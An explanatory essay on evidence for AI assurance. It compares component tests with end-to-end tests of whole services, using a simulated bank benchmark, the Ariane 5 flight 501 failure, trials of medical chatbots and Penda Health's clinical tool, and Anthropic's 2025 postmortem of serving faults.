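# Evidence from the whole AI service and from tests of its parts

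## Component tests, end-to-end tests and the step from one to the other

AI assurance uses evidence and argument to give others justified confidence in a claim about an AI system, such as that it is safe or reliable. Much of the evidence comes from tests. An organisation can test the parts of its system separately (the language model, the search function that supplies it with documents, the filters, the tools) or test the finished service as customers will use it. Evidence from the finished service is usually stronger, because it supports conclusions about live operation with fewer assumptions. But it is slow and expensive to collect, and it often does not show what caused a failure. So organisations also use results from the parts, and someone then has to explain why those results should hold for the service.

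Suppose a customer tells her bank's chat assistant that a taxi firm has charged her twice. A search program called a retriever looks through the bank's policy documents and passes the closest matches to a language model. The model writes a reply or calls a refund tool, which moves the money. An output filter checks each reply and blocks any that discloses another customer's data or promises something the bank does not offer. The assembled service is everything that acts between her request and its result, including these four parts, the standing instructions in the model's prompt, the servers, and the staff who take over difficult cases.

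The glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) defines a component as a part of a system that testers can examine in isolation (*Release Notes*, 2021). A component test covers one such part. To test the retriever, the bank might write a few hundred questions, note which document answers each, and count how often that document appears in the first ten results. In an end-to-end test, the tester starts where customers do and judges the final result. For example, she might log in as a customer, complain about the taxi, and then check both the account and what the assistant told her.

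The testing firm imbus, in its glossary *The software testing technical terms*, describes end-to-end testing as covering a business process from start to finish "under production-like circumstances". A test can meet the first condition without the second, by covering the whole process in a setting unlike the live one. A production-representative environment is a test setting that matches live operation in every respect that could change the result, and it takes work to build. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), recommends that testers reach the system by the same route as users, include its filters and its memory of earlier sessions, and reproduce faithfully what its tools send back. It also recommends isolating the test from live systems, which limits how closely the test can match live operation. For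 example, a test refund must not move real money, so the test can use at best a good copy of the refund tool.

Whether the copy is good enough is a question for an assurance case. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this in its glossary entry *assurance case* as a reasoned and auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. When the claim concerns safety, practitioners call it a safety case. The bank's claim might be that the assistant pays refunds only where policy allows. If part of the evidence comes from a component test, the case also needs a transfer argument, which states why the test result should hold in production.

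### Why evidence from the whole service carries more weight

The parts affect one another. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank much like the one above, with 698 documents, 97 customer-service tasks and a language model playing the customer. The assistant has to find the right documents and then use tools to make the right changes in the bank's database. Shi and colleagues ran each model under several conditions. In one, the model received exactly the documents the task required, which in effect tested it without the retriever. In four others, it had to search for them.

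With the documents supplied, Claude 4.5 Opus completed 39.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 32.7%. When the models had to search for the documents, GPT-5.2 did better under all four search conditions. With one widely used retriever, it completed 23.5% and Opus 18.3%. A bank that chose its model on the component test would have chosen the one that did worse in the assembled service. The margins are small, about five tasks out of 97 with that retriever and less than one task when the models searched through files with shell commands. The reversal is therefore better evidence that component tests can mislead than that GPT-5.2 is the better model. Scores have since risen, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a running table of results on this benchmark, lists the best model at 51.3%.

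The retriever's score also depends on which model writes the search queries. The same retriever found 57% of the needed documents when Opus wrote the queries, and 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them with its reasoning switched off.

Some faults arise only where one part of a service hands work to another. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had AI agents carry out the identity and money-laundering checks that a bank makes on its customers. In one design, a single agent handled the case from beginning to end. In a second, three stages worked in sequence, and each saw only the written summary from the stage before. In a third, a coordinating agent delegated work to subagents and read their reports. Li and Wang counted how often one part discovered a fact that mattered under the bank's policy, but the fact was missing from every summary on the way to the part that had to act on it.

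On tasks where the fact had to cross two boundaries, a 32-billion-parameter open model lost 9 of 16 facts in the three-stage design and 22 of 26 under the coordinator. The single agent lost none because it had no boundaries. When a warning sign was lost, a risky case went through without the required escalation. When the lost fact would have cleared the customer (a date of birth and nationality that did not match the listed person's), the agent escalated a case it should have closed.

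Li and Wang conclude that no individual component acted wrongly. That is debatable, since a summary that omits the decisive fact is a bad one. But a tester who sees only the summary can't tell what is wrong with it unless she knows what the next stage will need, which requires knowledge of the whole system. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. A stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, lost 1 of 30 facts in one divided design and 1 of 18 in the other. Only 8 of 596 runs met the full standard of success, so the experiment mostly compares different kinds of failure.

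Settings can matter as much as the choice of parts. With the same retriever, GPT-5.2 completed 23.5% of tasks in the simulated bank when set to reason at length before answering, and 8.3% with reasoning off. A bank that tests with long reasoning and then turns it down to save money and waiting time has tested a different service from the one it runs.

Customers use only the whole service, and how bad a model's error is depends on what surrounds the model. Singapore AISI gives the example of a model that makes things up. A general-purpose model might state a false historical fact, while a customer-service assistant might invent a refund policy and, if it has tools, issue a wrong refund.

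*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that aerospace auditors expect evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a system-level fault calls for a system-level test. AI practice is far from that standard. The paper cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of such measures, found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a component-level measurement to harm that users experienced. Component scores may still carry information about harm, but an organisation that relies on them for that purpose has little published work to support it.

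### What component tests offer

Component tests would be worth running even if end-to-end evidence were free and unlimited, because they help to find causes. When a refund conversation ends badly, the bank has several possible causes to consider. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate coding agents, complains that an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not what to fix. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, Opus failed about four tasks in five when it had to search with the embedding retriever, and three in five when it was given the right documents, so even a perfect retriever would not prevent most of the failures. A bank that had only the first number might spend months improving the search.

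*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using both end-to-end tests to establish overall quality and component tests to decide where to focus effort, but cautions that component tests may miss integration faults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly bases the decision whether to deploy on tests of the actual workflow.

End-to-end tests also take more time and work than component tests. *Position* points out that a single end-to-end run of a coding agent can take hours and yields only a little information. A test conversation with a bank's chat service is shorter, but it still needs a customer (real or simulated), a test account in the right state and a check of the outcome. A filter only takes in a message and returns a verdict, so the bank can run many thousands of messages through it, change one rule, and run the same messages again. This makes it possible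 to detect small differences that random variation would hide in a few hundred conversations.

Component tests have their clearest advantage with rare faults. Suppose the refund tool moves the money but loses its connection before confirming. The model may try again, and the customer gets two refunds. This might happen once in many thousands of live refunds, so an end-to-end test of ordinary conversations would very likely miss it. A tester who controls what the tool sends back can withhold the confirmation as often as she likes. End-to-end tests can also miss faults in the output filter. If the model seldom writes anything objectionable, these tests hardly exercise the filter, and a clean result is evidence about the model more than about the filter. Someone has to feed the filter bad messages directly to learn whether it works.

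### Four points on which a test can differ from production

Social scientists have long asked whether an experiment's result carries over to the place where it will be used. Campbell and Stanley, in a 1963 text that *External Validity* (2015) quotes, asked to what populations, settings, treatments and measurements an experimental effect generalises. For an AI service, the corresponding questions are about what was tested, how it was configured, its conditions of use and the outcome measured.

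The *thing tested* may differ from the system that serves customers. The bank may have tested the model alone through the supplier's interface, without a retriever or a filter. Or it may have tested nearly the whole system but replaced the refund tool with a dummy that always reports success. The dummy never rejects a closed account, so the test doesn't show what the assistant tells a customer whose refund has failed. If the live assistant passes difficult cases to staff, they are part of the service too, and a test that stops at the handover leaves out their work.

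*Configuration* means the exact versions and settings of all the parts. Suppose the bank ran its tests in March with long reasoning and ten documents per search. In May customers complain about the wait, so the operations team reduces the reasoning, and someone adds a line to the prompt asking for shorter answers. The configuration is now different from the one tested, although every part has the same name. Such changes are easy to overlook because each is small and sensible, and some are made by the supplier, where the bank can't see them.

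*Conditions of use* are everything external that the service has to handle: the people, what they ask, how many ask at once, and the state of the accounts and documents. Test questions written by bank staff tend to be clear and to contain one request each. Shi and colleagues list the simplicity of their simulated customers as a limitation of their work, since real customers differ in expertise, use local expressions and write ambiguous messages. Real customers also say things that are untrue. About 4% of the failures in the simulated bank occurred because the assistant accepted a customer's claim without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had already approved a disputed charge. A test set in which every customer is honest would not have revealed these failures.

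The *outcome measured* is the easiest point to overlook in a test report, because the score seems to answer the reader's question. Comparing the assistant's wording with a model answer doesn't show whether the money reached the right account. Shi and colleagues scored the final state of the database, which is much closer to what a bank cares about, but a conversation that books the correct refund and misinforms the customer about it would still pass. For this reason, Singapore AISI recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done. The score also depends on how successes are counted. With one retriever, GPT-5.2 completed 24.7% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 13.4% on all four attempts. Customers with the same problem expect the same treatment, so the lower figure may well be the relevant one.

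A result can still be useful despite a mismatch on one of these points. A filter that recognises account numbers by their format should still do so whichever retriever the bank installs, so a sentence of explanation may be enough to justify carrying that result over. The assistant's rate of correct refunds could shift with almost any change to the service, so carrying that result over needs much more justification.

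### Ariane 5 flight 501

In a well-documented case from rocketry, a component result did not carry over to the whole system. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off its path less than 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a single conversion between number formats (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The rocket measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference unit. The unit sent its readings to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The design was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Its software included an alignment routine that was useful only while the rocket stood on the pad. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the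 flight so that the launch team could resume the countdown after a late hold without spending 45 minutes or more on realignment. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality.

In flight, the routine kept calculating a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converting it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, the value exceeded that maximum and the software raised an error. The active unit shut down, as its specification required for any error, a fraction of a second after the reserve unit had stopped for the same reason. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed the data as flight data and swung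 the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity and partly because they judged that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This judgement was right for Ariane 4 trajectories. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the judgement against trajectory data. It also found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

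A lack of testing did not cause these events. The programme had four bodies of evidence about the unit, which compare with the actual flight as follows.

| Evidence | Thing tested | Configuration | Conditions of use | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 4 flights | Match: real unit in flight | Match: practically the same software | Failed: slower build-up of horizontal velocity | Match: success of the flight |
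| Tests of the unit on its own | Match: real unit | No difference reported | Failed: no Ariane 5 countdown, flight sequence or trajectory | Failed: tolerance of the physical environment, not correct readings in flight |
| Simulations of the complete flight | Failed: software stand-ins for both units | Failed: the flight software of the units was absent | Match: Ariane 5 trajectories, normal and degraded | Match: guidance and control over the flight |
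| Connection tests with the main computer | Match: real unit | No difference reported | Failed: no simulated flight | Failed: electrical and data-bus compatibility only |

Each of the four points matches in at least one row of the table, but no row matches on all of them. The Ariane 4 record came from real launches and was the best kind of end-to-end evidence about Ariane 4, but for Ariane 5 it was evidence about a component whose conditions of use had changed.

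The project originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but reversed the decision in 1992. The board lists four reasons: the units counted as fully qualified at equipment level; the test electronics could not reproduce their precision; the units ran on a 1-millisecond cycle and the simulator on a 6-millisecond one; and engineers could simulate failures of the unit only with a model of it. The last reason is the argument from rare faults for testing with a substitute. The board accepted all four as technically valid but still thought the decision wrong, because a system test also has to verify the whole system for its particular application. It allowed that a simulator may replace real equipment, but only after a careful check that earlier tests have fully covered what the simulator leaves out, which they had not done in this case.

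According to the board, a ground test of the unit alone would have exposed the fault in flight 501 if the testers had fed it simulated acceleration signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory and turned it on a table to imitate the rocket's rotation. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. Flight 501 is therefore not evidence against component tests. The missing test was feasible, and it differed from the tests the programme did run mainly in its conditions of use.

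For the assembled system, the board recommended a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, realistic input data, and complete closed-loop simulations (in which the rocket's simulated movements feed back into its sensors) before any mission. For the parts, it recommended that specifications and test requirements include trajectory data, that reviewers see every restriction on the use of equipment, and that engineers identify the code's hidden assumptions about the values it will receive. In its public summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency conceded that the equipment and system tests had not been "sufficiently representative". The agency undertook to use real equipment wherever possible, run real trajectories through the unit's electronics, and deliberately overlap successive tests of equipment, stage and system.

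## Medical chatbots tested alone and with their users

Tests of medical chatbots often leave out the patient, much as the simulations before flight 501 left out the inertial reference units. A person who asks a chatbot about a headache chooses which symptoms to mention, reads the reply and decides whether to call an ambulance. An end-to-end test of whether the chatbot helps people get the right care has to include the patient, because these choices affect the result. When the AI advises a clinician instead, the test has to include the clinician.

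### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested language models alone and with users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preprint of April 2025 that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Their randomised trial included 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

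Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

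The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases (99.2% for Llama 3, 94.7% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for Command R+) and chose the right level of care in 56.3% (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3). People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group on the level of care, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

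The scoring may explain part of the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer answers had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring doesn't explain the gap on the level of care in this way, because everyone picked one of five options, but that gap is much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance.

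### Where the answers went missing

Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Bean and colleagues searched the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models named one in about 69% of them (65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+). Participants included one in their final answers less than 35% of the time. So about 26% of cases went wrong before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least another 34% went wrong afterwards.

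Some of the early losses occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on an incidental term such as "Saudi Arabia". Thirty conversations are enough to show that these errors occur, but too few to estimate how often.

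It isn't always clear whether the user or the chatbot was at fault. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistent advice on nearly identical messages, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. A test that gives the chatbot the full scenario can't expose this problem, because the scenario always mentions the sudden onset.

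The larger loss came later, when people chose among the suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their selection was hardly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions. A participant who listed every suggestion would have scored about 69%. Asked to justify a decision, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A model that lists several possibilities does well when tested alone, but in use, someone without medical training has to choose among them.

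### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Trials with people take time and money, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the result. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. One used 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, chosen to match the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass, but these scores had little relation to how well participants did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases the model scored more than 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of its users answered the related scenario correctly.

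Tests with simulated patients come closer to real use. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. They ran 300 such conversations.

| Test | Who describes the symptoms | Whose answer counts | Relevant condition named | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The doctors, in full | The model's | 94.9% | 56.3% |
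| Simulated patient with a model | GPT-4o, from the doctors' text | GPT-4o's, as the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participant with a model | The participant, from the doctors' text | The participant's | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced some of the drop in accuracy on identifying conditions, but none of the drop on choosing the level of care. The simulated patients also varied less in their behaviour than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten runs or in none.

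A simulation that gives the wrong average could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To check this, the researchers plotted participants' score on each scenario against the simulated patients' score and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people also scored ten points higher on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model (the slope for GPT-4o was 0.33 ± 0.25), and they cover only one prompt and one model playing the patient. A better simulation might predict more, but its developer would have to show that with real people before using it in their place.

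Developers still rely on simulated users. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.10% accuracy in guiding simulated conversations through the American Medical Association's flowcharts, across 37,200 cases. Applying that figure to real patients assumes that simulated patients omit and misdescribe symptoms much as real ones do, which the Oxford results give reason to doubt.

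### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are at least two years old. A newer model may ask better follow-up questions or give one clear recommendation, and either would reduce the losses they found. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using the models would do better.

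Several later studies tested newer models without users, with mixed results. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended treating a harmless complaint at home. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, reports that Mount Sinai researchers found the opposite fault in an OpenAI health service, which missed more than half of emergencies.

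Such figures depend on the form of answer the tester asks for. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that four of six recent models scored 4 to 13 points higher when they had to answer a message with a letter than when they answered the same message in their own words, as chatbots do when people consult them.

The user's medical training seems to matter. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a 2026 randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge a list of suggestions, both of which the Oxford participants found hard. The trial is therefore consistent with the Oxford result but limits it to lay users. A closer check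 would repeat the Oxford comparison with a newer model and lay people. Syfrah lists a registered trial of this kind, which compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine.

Even a trial with people is only partly representative of a live service. The Oxford participants were paid volunteers who read about an illness and imagined having it. Sick people know their symptoms better than someone who has only read a description, and they have more reason to read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The trial could therefore make chatbots look either worse or better than they are with patients.

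The study's setup also differed from everyday use because participants reached the models through a research platform rather than the companies' own apps. When a technical fault stopped some models from replying in time, the researchers replaced the 98 participants affected. Replacing them was reasonable in a study of how people and models communicate, but users of a live service also experience its failures.

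Records of live use come from people with their own complaints, but they don't show whether the advice was right. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* examined 116,890 completed sessions from 2025 on Symptomate, a public website that asks about symptoms and recommends a level of care. The records cover only what users reported, what the site advised and what users said they would do next. The Oxford trial could score every answer because doctors had agreed on the correct one in advance, which is possible only with invented patients.

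### AI Consult at Penda Health

A study in Nairobi involved real patients and assessed whether their care was correct. Penda Health runs primary care clinics there, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Its tool AI Consult sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the officer must acknowledge, but she can still ignore the advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

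The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. Penda's quality team reviewed its output in 100 randomly selected cases, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

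Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically, and most of the problems it solved concerned timing and display. For example, its developers first planned to call the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the treatment, and changing it was awkward. An early design also showed nothing when the model had no objection, so officers waited in case a warning was still coming.

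From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The 57 officers with the tool and the 49 without it handled nearly 40,000 patient visits. (The paper's abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the totals for its two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

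For the officers without access, AI Consult ran in what Penda called shadow mode, analysing their notes and storing its signals without displaying them. Penda could therefore separate the quality of the alerts from their effect. It counted the visits that ended with a red signal still in place, meaning that the officer had not resolved the problem. At the start the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts was making almost no difference, even though the alerts were generally sound.

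Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that one reason was slow replies. With many officers using the tool at once, replies took far longer than in testing, and the advice often arrived too late. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. From March, it appointed experienced colleagues as advisers in each clinic and told each officer how their rate of unresolved red signals compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red signal fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

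The reduction in errors also changed. The table shows the difference between officers with and without the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | February (training only) | March and April (after repairs, with coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% fewer (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% fewer (1.0 to 18.8) |
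| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% fewer (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% fewer (6.8 to 18.3) |

GPT-4o was the underlying model in both periods. Its effect on diagnosis and treatment was too small to distinguish from zero in February but clear in the later period. Korom and colleagues attribute the change largely to active efforts to encourage use. They may be right, but Penda also made the tool faster and revised its prompts during the first month, and officers gained practice. No group had the faster tool without the coaching, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes. The intervals for the two periods also overlap.

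During the first month, clinicians saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant died. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending a check of the child's breathing and oxygen treatment. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not appear reliably then. A test of the model's answers alone would have counted this case as a success, since it would not have checked whether the alerts were displayed.

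The panel judged written records, which is a weakness of the study. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so part of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients responded. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

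A later trial measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients of 103 Penda officers between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as an unresolved complaint that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

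Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a halving of failures, so the trial makes an effect that large unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The records improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, independent doctors more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool.

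Those doctors also reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. They considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so officers had less encouragement than Penda had given in March and April. It remains unknown whether coaching would have improved patients' outcomes.

In 42 of the 1,000 cases, the doctors rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The trial linked no serious harm to the tool, but its six deaths and 27 hospital admissions were too few to reveal much about rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewing the alerts directly is therefore the more practical way to find dangerous advice, though it can't show how often an officer would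 act on it.

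## Claude in August and September 2025: faults in how the model was served

At Penda Health, officers using the same GPT-4o model made fewer errors after engineers sped up the software around it and colleagues coached the officers. By contrast, in August and September 2025, some answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse even though the trained models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that run a model and deliver its answers.

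A trained model is a very large collection of numbers. To answer a request, a server combines these numbers with the user's text and calculates, for each token (a word or part of a word), the probability that it comes next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Anthropic does this on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so two customers who ask the same model the same question may get answers computed by different programs. Anthropic aims to keep customers from noticing any difference.

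### Three faults in one month

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, a routing error sent some ordinary, short requests to these servers, which made the answers worse. (Anthropic does not explain why a setting for long texts worsens answers to short requests.) On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the same servers.

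The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, corrupted the output. It caused a calculation error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault affected the choice of the next token. Suppose a bank's assistant has written "Your refund will arrive on", and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 60%, "Tuesday" 30%, "Friday" 9.5% and all other tokens 0.5% together. To avoid nonsense, the server keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability that is typically 99% or 99.9%, and draws one of them at random. It therefore has to rank the tokens, which is complicated because a Claude model runs on tens of chips and each chip calculates only some of the probabilities.

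In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token ("Monday" in the example) when they were set to always choose it. The cause was rounding, since some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. For example, 0.412 and 0.413 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit one. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

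In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the improbable tokens, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results. Whether a customer got a sound answer could therefore depend on how many other requests the chip was processing at the time.

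The table gives the extent of each fault on Anthropic's own platform.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September and fully rolled out by 16 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected routing |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models; 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not published | Setting reversed; new check for unexpected characters before each release |
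| Wrong choice of token | Haiku 3.5; possibly some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published | Change reversed; exact method in place of the approximate one |

Customers who reached Claude through other companies had far less trouble. The second and third faults did not occur on those companies' platforms. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If a bank had tested Sonnet 4 on Bedrock in late August but served its customers through Anthropic's own platform, its test results would not have reflected the service its customers received, even though the model was the same.

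### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the model, and a small group of users received the change first, but these checks did not prevent the three faults. Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two faults on 9 September and adds Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. Only the post-mortem of 17 September mentions the corrupted characters.

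The model's weights did not change between July and late August, so a benchmark run on a healthy server would have scored no lower in late August. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, altered the model itself. Claude's live service now differed from the tested model in the code that generates text from the weights and, on certain servers and chips, in its configuration. The conditions of use also mattered, because the third fault depended on batch size and the first became much worse after the load-balancing change.

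Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding benchmark may count a task as solved if the final program works, even if the model first wrote a line of nonsense and then corrected it. The user has to wait for the correction and may stop trusting the tool. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong.

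Two other problems slowed the investigation. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. They also had no good way to link complaints to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

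### Faults that an average hides

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the fault lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A programmer may send dozens of messages in a day. If the service had routed each one independently, 45 messages at the initial rate would have given a 30% chance of at least one error. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the next ones in the conversation usually did too. So some people had whole conversations with a degraded service while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

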